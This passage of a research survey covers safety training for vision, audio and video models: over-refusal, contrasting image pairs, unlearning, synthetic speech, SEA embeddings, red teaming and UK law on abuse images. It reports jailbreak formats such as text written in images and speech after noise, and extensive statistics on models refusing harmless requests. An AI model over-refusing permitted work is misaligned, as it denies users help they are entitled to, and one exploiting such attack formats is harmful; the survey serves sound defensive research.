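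Simply adding a picture can also affect refusals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless typed requests that sound risky. Over-refusal rose from 40.0% to 74.1% in Qwen3-VL-2B, and from 56.8% to 71.9% in a LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard. In a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained without VLGuard's safety examples, over-refusal fell from 20.9% to 4.8%. Perhaps VLGuard taught the model to associate images with refusing. But the blank image raised over-refusal in some other models and lowered it in others, and the experiment didn't trace the effect to their training data.

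Chen and colleagues' remedy was to remove the refusals from the training data, so that no word could become linked to them. They used unlearning, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with text, but in two other forms. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the harmful examples as rejected answers with no preferred answer beside them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal state M(x) for a harmful example x by pulling it toward a random vector v:

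L = ‖M(x) − c · v‖²

The number c sets the size of the target vector. Both methods also train on harmless examples to preserve ordinary abilities. In the table, an attack with three rewordings succeeds if any of the three gets a harmful answer.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, three rewordings | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, one rewording |
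|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Supervised, VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Allowing three attempts raises the attack success rate for any model, as the first row shows, but unlearning also did better with a single rewording, with 5% of attacks succeeding after RMU compared with 25% after supervised training.

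RMU improved safety, but afterward 94% of the answers to harmful questions in their original wording were irrelevant text, and only 5% were refusals. A user who asked about mixing bleach and ammonia might get neither a warning nor a safe alternative. Chen and colleagues also tested only LLaVA-1.5, in two sizes, and did not try the more obvious remedy of balancing the opening words. Their results are good evidence that the shortcut exists, but don't show that contrasting examples would remove it.

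*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes an experiment with text models that used 248 harmless requests, written around refusal-triggering cues taken from harmful training requests. Training with these caused much less over-refusal than training with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, so a small set of well-matched examples can reduce over-refusal more than a large unmatched one.

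### Harmless questions with refusals as answers

If models rely so heavily on surface features, the harmful content of the training data may matter less than developers assume. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with one change at a time. They swapped the harmful pictures for ordinary ones, cut the explanations from the refusals, or deleted VLGuard's harmless questions. Each time, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench stayed below 0.2%, compared with 96.4% before training. Three other models gave similar results, except that when a model built on Llama 3 was trained with the swapped pictures, 38.4% of FigStep's attacks, which are written as text in images, succeeded.

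Wang and colleagues then dropped all the harmful data. They took 2,000 questions about medical images, replaced every answer with a one-line apology and refusal, and mixed them with 5,000 ordinary examples. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on this mix with the same model trained on VLGuard.

| Test | Before training | VLGuard | Refused medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, attack success | 96.4% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
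| FigStep, attack success | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Harmless typed questions answered | 92.0% | 77.2% | 90.4% |
| Harmful typed questions refused | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

Refusals made up 29% of the new training set, but the trained model refused almost all of the attacks and still answered most harmless questions. If it had simply learned to refuse 29% of the time, about 71% of the attacks would still have succeeded. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already recognise the harm, but that its image training, which contained hardly any refusals, had taught it to comply whenever there was a picture.

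This supports the view that refusals learned from text survive in the language model, but only for a narrow range of attacks. Both image tests rely heavily on harmful words written in the picture, and neither tests harm by combination. The researchers also counted refusals by matching refusal phrases, which the training had taught the model to produce. The model began to refuse ordinary tasks too, including 11.6% of one set of image tasks. Wang and colleagues think this happened because many of the medical questions asked for image descriptions. When refusals made up only a few percent of a much larger training set, more than 99% of FigStep attacks still succeeded.

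One result counts against contrasting examples. VLGuard pairs harmful and harmless questions about the same picture, yet deleting the harmless questions barely changed over-refusal. The model answered 76.8% of harmless typed questions without them and 77.2% with them. However, the training data still included 5,000 ordinary examples. When Wang and colleagues removed those instead, refusals rose to two-thirds of the data and the model answered only 52.0% of the harmless typed questions. For these attacks, the proportion of refusals mattered far more than the pairing.

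### Pairs of images with opposite answers

Pairing should help most with harm by combination, where a model can't tell from the words alone whether to refuse. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 53,101 requests, including 10,115 contrasting pairs. The two requests in a pair use the same question with different images, one that makes it harmful and one that makes it harmless. For example, "Can I mix these to clean the bath?" could come with a photograph of bleach and ammonia or one of bleach and water. A model that uses only the question will judge exactly half of the paired requests correctly.

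Wu and colleagues made the pairs with an image-editing model, turning some harmful scenes harmless and some harmless scenes harmful. If all the edits had been in one direction, a model trained on the pairs could have used traces of editing as another shortcut.

A model can lower the usual preference loss without using the image, as the bottle example showed. Wu and colleagues therefore add a loss, called CoPO, that keeps the answer fixed and compares the two images:

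L = −log σ(β · [r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

Here q is the question, y is the chosen answer for image m, m′ is the other image, and r is the answer's gain in log-probability, as in the DPO loss.

A model can reduce this loss only by responding differently to the two images. If training makes "No, the fumes are poisonous" more likely by the same amount, however large, for both photographs, the bracket is zero and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. If r is 1.5 for the ammonia photograph and −0.5 for the water photograph, the bracket is 2 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.598.

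To compare datasets, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples. They then trained copies of each on preference pairs from five datasets, including their own. The table gives the average share of safe answers on eight tests.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 80.8% | 92.0% |
| Shared starting model | 87.1% | 89.0% | 90.5% |
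| + RLHF-V | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| + MM-RLHF | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| + SPA-VL | 93.8% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| + Safe RLHF-V | 93.7% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| + ContraSafe-VL | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

ContraSafe-VL's average lead over the best alternative was only 0.8 to 1.4 points, but it was 2.7 to 4.2 points on VLSBench, where the danger appears only in the image. On JailbreakV, where the text usually reveals the harm, another dataset did better for two of the three models. One would expect this pattern if the pairs taught the models to use images. Wu and colleagues also report that models trained on ContraSafe-VL over-refused less than those trained on the other datasets.

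But the comparison favours ContraSafe-VL in two ways. Only the ContraSafe-VL run used the extra loss, so the table can't separate the effects of the data and the loss. Also, two of the models that helped label the dataset scored the results, one for safety and the other for over-refusal. Training on their labels could teach a model to match any quirks in their judgements, which would raise its scores without improving its answers.

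A separate experiment on Qwen2-VL gives better evidence for the pairs. Wu and colleagues kept the extra loss but replaced each contrasting image with a random crop of the original. This gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal, so the content of the second image mattered, not just its presence.

Contrasting pairs can also contain shortcuts. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined the MSSBench test set, which pairs the same question with a safe and an unsafe scene. In the chat portion of MSSBench, the unsafe images tended to be larger. Labelling an image unsafe whenever its longest side exceeded 640 pixels gave the right answer 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. Training on such pairs could teach a model to judge safety by image size.

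Barrios and Barrios also found that models often rank two scenes correctly but label one of them wrongly. In one pair, a user wants camera settings for photographing moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second, so it ranked them correctly but called both safe. Most of the 14 open models tested ranked scenes better than they labelled them. CoPO widens the difference between two images but doesn't set the point at which a model should refuse, so the rest of the training has to set it.

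### Answers copied from a teacher

Over-refusal can also come from the answers in the training data. Developers often have a stronger model, called a teacher, write the reasoning and safe replies that their own model learns to imitate. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way that was shown a picture of people playing basketball and asked whether "Shoot!!" was a safe thing to say. Its reasoning noted that the context pointed to basketball, but it refused because the word could also be violent.

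Two copies of LLaVA-CoT, a vision-language model that reasons before it answers, were trained on the same 4,055 requests. One copy learned from the answers in Think-in-Safety, a dataset written by a teacher model. The other learned from answers that LLaVA-CoT had written itself. For each harmful request, LLaVA-CoT first reasoned with a safety warning in the prompt, then rewrote that reasoning to explain the harm, and finally wrote a refusal based on the new reasoning. It answered the harmless requests without this guidance.

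The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, R1-OneVision, and also tested VLGuard and MSR-Align, another dataset written by a teacher.

| Training data | LLaVA-CoT, attack success | LLaVA-CoT, over-refusal | R1-OneVision, attack success | R1-OneVision, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 85.2% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
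| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| Model's own answers | 1.7% | 55.9% | 2.6% | 58.7% |

Yousaf and colleagues suggest that a teacher has its own reasoning style and threshold for refusing, and that a model trained on its answers picks up both. Training on the model's own answers cut over-refusal by 16 points for LLaVA-CoT and 11 for R1-OneVision, with similar safety. But the answers to harmless requests changed too, so some of the improvement may have come from helpful replies in the model's own style rather than from how it wrote its refusals.

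Over-refusal was still far higher than before safety training. In one of the two tests behind these averages, the model also has to judge whether a sentence is safe in context, so the test measures wrong judgements as well as refusals to help. The new method did worse than Think-in-Safety on pictures in which a prohibition sign or similar cue shows that the harmful act is being discouraged, refusing 71.8% of them compared with 62.0%.

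The rewriting step resembles critique and revision in Constitutional AI, but the prompt tells the model that the request is harmful and should be declined. The method therefore depends on correctly labelled requests.

The wording of refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that training on stock refusal sentences made text models rely on superficial cues. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level. The evidence for images is mixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the explanatory refusals in VLGuard with bare apologies, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fewer harmless typed questions (70.8%, down from 77.2%), but the 13-billion-parameter version answered about as many.

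### Speech that background sound makes harmless

In a recording, the contrast can come from background sound. "Finish him off!" sounds like a threat on its own, but not over the noise of a video game. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether audio models take such sounds into account. It pairs each of 50 background scenes, including farms, kitchens, emergencies and sports, with ten alarming spoken lines. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed expanded these 500 recordings to 3,000. People who checked a sample of 50 judged 92% of the lines harmful alone and 95% harmless with the background.

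The table shows how often 12 models refused the lines with and without the background. The last column is calculated from the benchmark's combined score, 2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O), where O is the refusal rate with the background and T is the rate without it.

| Model | Refused with harmless background | Refused as speech alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8% | 68.8% |
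| MiMo-V2-Omni | 45.4% | 56.8% |
| Step-Audio 2 | 44.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | 90.4% |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 26.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-Audio Mini | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | 83.4% |

The background sounds barely changed how often GPT-Audio refused overall. GPT-Audio Mini had one of the lowest over-refusal rates, but it refused only a quarter of the lines it should have refused. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio distinguished the two cases best. They may have interpreted the scenes correctly, or the background noise may have made the alarming words harder to detect.

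Many of the models could apparently use the context when it was written out. All 12 refused less when Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background. Asking GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering cut its over-refusal from 43% to 18%. Steering the internal states of three open models away from refusal also reduced over-refusal, but the models then refused fewer harmful lines too.

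AOR-Bench is a test, and Yang and colleagues did not train a model on its pairs. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) describes safety training for three audio models, with a penalty intended to limit over-refusal. But Yang and colleagues point out that the paper's tests were converted from text benchmarks, so those tests can't show whether a model uses background sound.

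Users can also choose the background sound in their recordings. If crowd noise appeared only with harmless requests in the training set, a model could learn to treat any request with crowd noise as safe, and an attacker could play crowd noise to get a harmful request answered. The training set would also need harmful requests with the same sounds.

### How much of the data should be harmful

People who favour training on attacks can fairly reply that training on contrasting examples also depends on harmful ones. Every ContraSafe-VL pair contains a harmful example, and 54% of the dataset is unsafe. The 248 harmless text requests came from cues in harmful ones, and Yousaf and colleagues started from an existing set that included attacks. Wang and colleagues used no harmful examples, but their model refused fewer harmful typed questions than the one trained on VLGuard. The disagreement is therefore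 partly about what proportion of the training examples should be harmful.

A simplified model shows why proportions matter. Suppose a share u of the training requests is harmful, and the model learns to refuse a request x with the probability that x is harmful. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of refusal = log(u / (1 − u)) + log(P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless))

The first term is the same for every request, so a larger share of attacks makes the model stricter about everything. The second term depends on the request, and contrasting examples can improve it because a feature that is equally common in harmful and harmless requests no longer affects it.

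A harmless request might have features that are three times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones. If a quarter of the training data is harmful, the odds of refusal are 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, a probability of 10%. If two-thirds is harmful, the odds are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but over-refusal also rose when Wang and colleagues removed the ordinary examples.

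Experiments with text models support the same conclusion. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a larger share of safety data generally improved safety but increased over-refusal. With one dataset, a small amount greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes increased it again, possibly because the model overfitted to a narrow set of risks. Shayegani and colleagues found that their training on box-drawing requests, which had raised over-refusal on MOSSBench, also raised refusals of harmful versions of the same requests.

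More training data doesn't always increase over-refusal, though. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on increasing amounts of ContraSafe-VL, over-refusal rose from 4.1% with 1,000 examples to 8.9% with 20,000, then fell to 6.3% with the full dataset. The share of safe answers at those three sizes was 87.9%, 95.9% and 96.9%.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes safety training for text models that includes harmless requests that look like attacks, such as ones framed as role-play. The model responds to each request four times, and a guard model picks out the responses that aren't refusals. One of those becomes the training answer, so the model learns to help with the request in its own words.

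## Producing harmful images, speech and mixed requests for training

Someone has to make the attack examples used in training, and each added modality roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. A request can contain any combination of text, images, audio and video, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities: four single modalities, six pairs, four triples and one with all four.

Each modality also allows several renderings. An image can carry a phrase as a picture, as writing or as both, for example. If r is the number of renderings in a modality, the number of forms a request can take is

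N = (1 + r_text) × (1 + r_image) × (1 + r_audio) × (1 + r_video) − 1

The 1 in each bracket stands for leaving that modality out. With one rendering per modality, N is the basic 15. With one rendering for text and three for each of the other modalities, N is 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 127. If the developer also wants every recording in five different voices, audio has 3 × 5 = 15 renderings and N rises to 511.

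The table starts from 1,000 typed requests and assumes that a person needs one minute to check that a new version keeps the original meaning. The row with 24 forms matches the number of forms in Omni-SafetyBench.

| Forms per request | New examples | Hours of checking | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14,000 | 233 | 6 |
| 24 | 23,000 | 383 | 10 |
| 127 | 126,000 | 2,100 | 53 |
| 511 | 510,000 | 8,500 | 213 |

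The larger numbers are upper limits because some forms make no sense. For example, a recording of a single phrase isn't a request unless something else supplies the question.

Checking a sample takes much less time. Suppose a checker looks at 400 of the 126,000 examples, which takes less than seven hours, and finds 20 bad ones. The error rate is then about 5%, give or take roughly two points, so between 3,600 and 9,000 of the examples are probably bad. The developer learns whether the conversion works well enough to use, but not which examples to throw out.

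Producing safety data in every format may not be worth the effort, since Pan and colleagues gained little from converting it into the formats they tested. The money may be better spent on well-made data in a few formats than on thin coverage of all of them.

### Reading typed requests aloud

Spoken requests are the easiest to produce, because text-to-speech software can read a whole collection of typed requests aloud. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the company ran text-to-speech on its text safety datasets to train Phi-4-Multimodal, a small open model that takes text, images and audio. These datasets combined public preference data, in-house data and examples that Microsoft added after its testers found weaknesses. Microsoft had also used machine translation to extend them to all eight supported languages.

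Microsoft acknowledges that the recordings contain only voices and that it did not train against attacks that work only in audio. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-4-Multimodal gave harmful answers to 3.25% of spoken requests and 4% of typed ones. Aloufi and colleagues, using a different measure, found the same model less safe with speech than with text, so the conversion may have worked less well than Microsoft's figures suggest.

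Another of Microsoft's tests used requests that a typed collection is likely to leave out, because they have no typed version to convert. Testers asked the model to guess things about the speaker, such as religion, profession or medical conditions, from the voice alone, and it did so on 27% of the test prompts. Microsoft reduced the rate to 0.4% with a system message, which protects users only where a developer includes it.

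Microsoft discloses much less about images. It lists safety among the subjects of its image training data but does not give the size or source of the safety portion. Beyond that, it describes only tests.

Synthetic speech can also go wrong in ways that nobody hears, because nobody listens to most of it. For its general training data that pair images with spoken questions, Microsoft used an automatic check. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, and the company compared the transcript with the original text using the word error rate:

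WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original

Suppose the original request is "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath?" and the transcript has "pneumonia" for "ammonia". One of the ten words is wrong, so the error rate is 10%. A filter that accepts error rates up to 10% would keep the recording, even though the mistake removes the danger and the label still calls for a refusal. For safety data, a developer would do better to require the key words to match exactly.

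In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did a smaller conversion while building a guard model for all four modalities. They turned 10,000 randomly chosen prompts from WildGuardMix, a text safety dataset, into speech. They also took 13,617 English clips from MuTox, an audio dataset for detecting toxicity and harassment.

Zhu and colleagues' full training set has more than 210,000 examples, but only about 1% of them mix modalities. These are 2,240 image-and-text pairs from VLSBench, a test set by Hu and colleagues. No examples combine text with audio or text with video, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of detailed mixed datasets. Their set therefore covers five of the 15 combinations, and because one of those five comes from VLSBench, that benchmark can no longer serve as an independent test of models trained on the full set.

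### Harmful and safe speech in pairs

Text-to-speech can also produce the contrasting examples discussed in the previous section. For *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took harmful typed questions from existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless question in similar words. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. They then turned both versions into speech and paired every recording with the same typed request for detailed steps.

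They built one of their sets from FigStep. After dropping questions that asked for legal, medical or financial advice, they had 350 pairs on seven topics. They used 100 to develop their method and kept 250 for testing. The method steers a model's internal states while it answers and involves no training, but the same pairs could serve as training data.

A defensive instruction in the prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful speech from 62% to 90%, but it also raised refusals on the safe halves of the pairs from 21.6% to 63.6%. A developer who checked only AirBench, a general test of audio understanding, would have missed this problem, because the model still refused fewer than 3% of requests there.

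Both halves of each pair come from the same text-to-speech system, though, so the pairs contrast only words and can't teach a model that tone of voice or background noise changes what a speaker means. They may also contain a shortcut that lets a model tell the halves apart without recognizing harm. When Lin and colleagues plotted Qwen2-Audio's internal states, the harmful and safe recordings were already far apart in the early layers, while the typed versions separated only later. The model may detect harm in speech very early, but the two groups might also differ in something simpler, such as length, and anyone who trains on such pairs should rule that out first.

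### What synthetic speech leaves out

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on typed requests converted to speech, and the *GPT-4o System Card* describes the limits of this method. Synthetic speech may not represent real users' intonation and emotion, background noise, or cross-talk, where several people speak at once. Some typed text also converts badly, such as equations, code, and text that depends on spacing or symbols. OpenAI described these limits for tests, but they also apply to training recordings made the same way.

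Some of these gaps are easier for a developer to fill than others. Mixing recorded noise or a second voice into clean speech is simple, but intonation is harder. A sentence like "You'd better be home by ten" can be a joke or a threat, so the developer needs a voice that can perform both and someone to judge which one each recording conveys. The developer can't rely on the answer carried over from the typed request, because the typed sentence doesn't show which meaning is intended.

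### Making pictures and video

The simplest way to put a request into a picture is to write the words on a plain background. This is nearly free, and text recognition software can check the result. But it mainly teaches a model to apply its refusals to writing in images, rather than to requests that depend on the objects shown, such as two bottles in a photograph.

A generated picture may not show the intended object or scene, and checking takes time. For each harmful phrase in VA-SafetyBench, a video and audio test set from *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote five scene descriptions and a video generator made a five-second clip from each. A person then picked the clip that best matched the phrase. For 1,000 phrases, watching all 5,000 clips once would take almost seven hours, not counting time spent choosing.

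Even after this selection, the tested models often misunderstood the videos and so gave harmless answers. Including such videos in a training set would wrongly teach a model to refuse clips in which it detects nothing harmful.

A commercial image generator has its own safety training, so it will refuse some of the pictures that a safety team requests, and it will refuse more often on some subjects than on others. Suppose a developer has 500 typed requests about fraud and 500 about violence, and the generator refuses 5% of the fraud requests and 80% of the violence requests. The resulting image set has 475 examples of fraud and 100 of violence, so it is 83% fraud instead of half. If the developer used milder descriptions, the generator would refuse fewer of them, but some of the resulting pictures would no longer show the harm.

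Open generators with fewer restrictions refuse fewer requests, but they can't draw things well that were rare in their training data. OpenAI, for example, filters explicit material out of the data it uses to train image generators. Such filtering can make a generator a poor source of examples for the categories that most concern a safety team.

### Collected material and red teaming

Real photographs and recordings have the bad lighting, clutter, accents and poor microphone quality that generators leave out. OpenAI took its images for GPT-4V from the web. But collected material seldom comes with a request. A recording of someone shouting abuse is useful for training a guard model, which only has to label it. To train a model that answers users, someone also has to write a question about the recording and a good reply.

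Collected datasets can also contain synthetic material. About 85% of the video examples in the OmniGuard training set are clips from SafeSora, a dataset of AI-generated video.

Red teaming supplies attacks the developer had not thought of. More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o from March to June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested a model that took only audio and text. The second phase added images and had 30 testers, and in the last phase 65 people used live audio and video in the phone app. Testers in each later phase therefore explored combinations that earlier testers could not.

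A hundred people can't write a training set as large as the table above implies, and they tend to keep searching where they have already found failures. OpenAI addressed the first problem by using some of the findings to guide the generation of synthetic data. It also reused red-team material with a variety of voices to test whether its safeguards still held. This division of labour seems the most sensible, since people are good at finding new kinds of failure and software is good at producing many more examples of them.

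### SEA: examples with no picture or recording

Lu and colleagues' method, SEA (synthetic embedding augmented safety alignment), produces training data without making images, videos or recordings. It relies on the observation that only the model has to be able to interpret training data. A person doesn't need to recognise a picture of a paper boat if the model responds to it as one. Instead of drawing the boat, SEA searches for an embedding, a set of numbers that an encoder might have produced from a drawing of it.

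The search begins with a typed request, such as "How do I make a paper boat?" (a harmless stand-in). A language model picks out the key phrase, labels it as a product or an activity, and replaces it, so the question becomes "How do I make this product?"

The next step is to write two questions about the missing image, along with the answers the model should give. The first question is what product the image shows, and the answer is "a paper boat". The second is what style the image is in, and the answer is a style chosen at random, which keeps the embeddings from all being alike.

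The encoder then processes a blank image, and its output becomes the starting value of the embedding E. For video the starting point is a blank video, and for audio it is silence. The whole model stays frozen while training changes E to reduce the loss

L(E) = −½ · [log P(content answer | content question, E) + log P(style answer | style question, E)]

Suppose the model initially gives the right content answer a probability of 0.01 and the right style answer a probability of 0.1. The loss is ½ × (4.61 + 2.30) = 3.45. When the probabilities reach 0.9 and 0.8, the loss has fallen to 0.16. Unlike ordinary training, this process lowers the loss by changing the input while the parameters stay fixed.

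After every ten updates, the program tests the model on both questions. It stops once the style answer is right and the content answer matches the product name exactly, or the activity with at most one word different. The finished embedding then goes into the safety data in place of an image, together with the reworded question and the safe answer from the original typed example. Supervised training or DPO then proceeds as usual, except that the encoder isn't used.

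Making each embedding took about 24 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, 20 for Qwen2-VL (with video) and 12 for Qwen2-Audio on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. At LLaVA-1.5's speed, 3,000 image embeddings take about 20 hours to make, without anyone checking pictures.

Lu and colleagues compared models trained on 3,000 typed examples with models trained on the same examples after SEA. The table shows attack success rates for a demanding format in each modality: an image with a picture and a written phrase, a video that ends with a written phrase, and a phrase spoken after three seconds of noise.

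| Training | Images, LLaVA-1.5 | Video, Qwen2-VL | Audio, Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 69.2% | 34.3% |
| Supervised, typed | 37.7% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Supervised, SEA | 2.7% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| DPO, typed | 52.8% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
| DPO, SEA | 23.2% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

SEA did much better than the alternatives in every comparison. Against speech after noise, DPO on typed examples did not reduce successful attacks, while DPO with SEA removed almost nine-tenths of them. In the image test, attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time after supervised training on 3,000 VLGuard examples with real pictures, more often than after training with SEA's invented embeddings. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may misread a real photograph, whereas SEA keeps adjusting an embedding until the model reads it as intended.

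These are some of the best results for any method that starts from typed data, but there are reasons to discount them a little. The training questions describe the image as showing an activity or a product and then refer to "this activity" or "this product", and many of the test questions have nearly the same form. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to refuse the template, and Lu and colleagues did not test harmless requests that share it.

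The figures for the untrained video model are also inconsistent. One table gives Qwen2-VL an attack success rate of 20% on plain generated videos, and another gives 64%. This affects any claim about how much SEA improved the original model on those videos, but not the comparison between typed training and SEA.

Supervised training with SEA also lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME, a general image test, from 1,486 to 1,114, about as much as training with typed examples did. DPO left the score almost unchanged at 1,463, so Lu and colleagues recommend DPO even though it stopped fewer attacks.

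The embeddings are less reliable than the first check suggests, because some represent the intended phrase only when the question is worded in certain ways. The search succeeded for at least 93% of examples in every modality. But when the researchers asked about the content in different words, the model gave the intended answer for 97% of the audio embeddings, 88% of the image embeddings and only 70% of the video embeddings.

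SEA's design also limits it in other ways. It starts after the encoder, so it can't help a model whose encoder discards the important detail, or one that an attacker fools with tiny changes to pixels. It can handle a phrase that names a product or an activity, but it has no obvious way to represent a threatening tone, a face, or the small difference between a red light and a green one. Harm by combination often depends on such details. An embedding also works only with the model that produced it, so a developer with a new encoder has to make new embeddings. And because nobody can look at an embedding, developers can check its content only through the model they are training.

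### Voices, faces and private information

Harmful requests made with a real person's voice or face can misrepresent that person. If a developer clones someone's voice to record such requests, that person appears to be planning crimes. OpenAI made GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors, and it warns that copying a speaker from a short clip could make impersonation and fraud easier. As with voice actors, developers should get a speaker's agreement before making safety recordings, and the speaker should know what the voice will be saying.

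Synthetic voices and faces avoid much of this problem, but they can't teach every rule. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify celebrities by their voices. Synthetic voices belong to no real person, so a model trained only on them could learn to decline when it doesn't recognise the speaker and still name the people it does recognise. At least some of the examples need speakers the model could identify.

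Filtering out private information causes a similar problem. Microsoft removed public speech examples in which its software detected personal details, and OpenAI removed images from GPT-4o's training data when people had opted out. Filters like these also remove material needed for training examples about privacy, such as a photo of an identity card paired with a request to track down its owner. This material is easy to replace, though, because a card with an invented name works just as well.

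### Sexual images of children

In the UK it is a crime to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. A safety team that generated such images to teach a model to refuse them would therefore be committing a crime, however carefully it handled them.

Before the change, criminal liability also prevented developers from checking whether their models would produce this material, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. The Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, includes a "technology testing defence". This lets a government minister permit particular organisations to hold image generators built for abuse, for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. An earlier government announcement,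 *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

The factsheet describes this as a power to give permission, so a company can't rely on it until a minister has used it. The factsheet gives testing as its example and does not mention collecting or creating images to train a model. A developer who wants to do either would need legal advice and probably explicit permission.

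The same Act creates a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act includes defences for the intelligence agencies, for the regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might argue that refusal training prevents crime, but that defence is written for the new offence, and other laws cover making and possessing the images themselves. The official text marks the new offence as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force.

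The United States also makes it a crime to possess sexual images of children, and a brief search found no official document that gives AI developers a comparable testing defence. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a safe harbor proposed by Stanford researchers that would let companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. Supporters of the proposal presumably saw no adequate protection in existing law. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports on a separate bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim about removing such images from training data. The search did not establish whether Congress has acted on either idea.

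For this category, most developers have to depend on text. They can train a model to refuse typed requests, or add harmful questions to ordinary photographs, and then test, as far as the law allows, what carries over. They can also compare uploads with a database of known images, which requires no training on the images. British border officers scan devices this way. According to the factsheet, the method can't detect images that aren't yet in the database, such as newly made ones.

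## Labelling requests that mix text, images and sound

After a developer has a picture or recording for a training request, someone still has to label the request. A request converted from text can keep its original label if the conversion preserved the meaning. A new combination of text, images or sound has to be labelled as a whole, because a developer can't calculate its label from the labels for its parts.

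### Why labels for the parts are not enough

Suppose a developer has two captions and two photographs, one of a bottle of bleach and one of a bottle of ammonia. The table gives the correct label for each combination.

| Caption | Photograph of bleach | Photograph of ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| "I just cleaned the bath with bleach. Can I go over it with this?" | Safe | Unsafe |
| "I just cleaned the bath with ammonia. Can I go over it with this?" | Unsafe | Safe |

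Both photographs and both captions are harmless on their own. A program that has only the labels for the parts receives "safe, safe" for all four pairings, so it must give them all the same verdict and get two wrong.

Adding up finer risk scores doesn't help. If the photographs score p₁ and p₂ and the captions score c₁ and c₂, the scores of the two safe combinations sum to p₁ + c₁ + p₂ + c₂, and so do those of the two unsafe ones. No threshold can therefore separate the unsafe combinations from the safe ones, so the labeller has to look at the whole request.

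He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, built 123 sets like this one, each crossing two images with two requests. In one set, the images are two crops showing a lifting sling, and only one crop shows the damage. The user wants help either with lifting a load or with a lesson in which the sling carries nothing. The researchers measure how much the effect of the request depends on the image:

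Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁)

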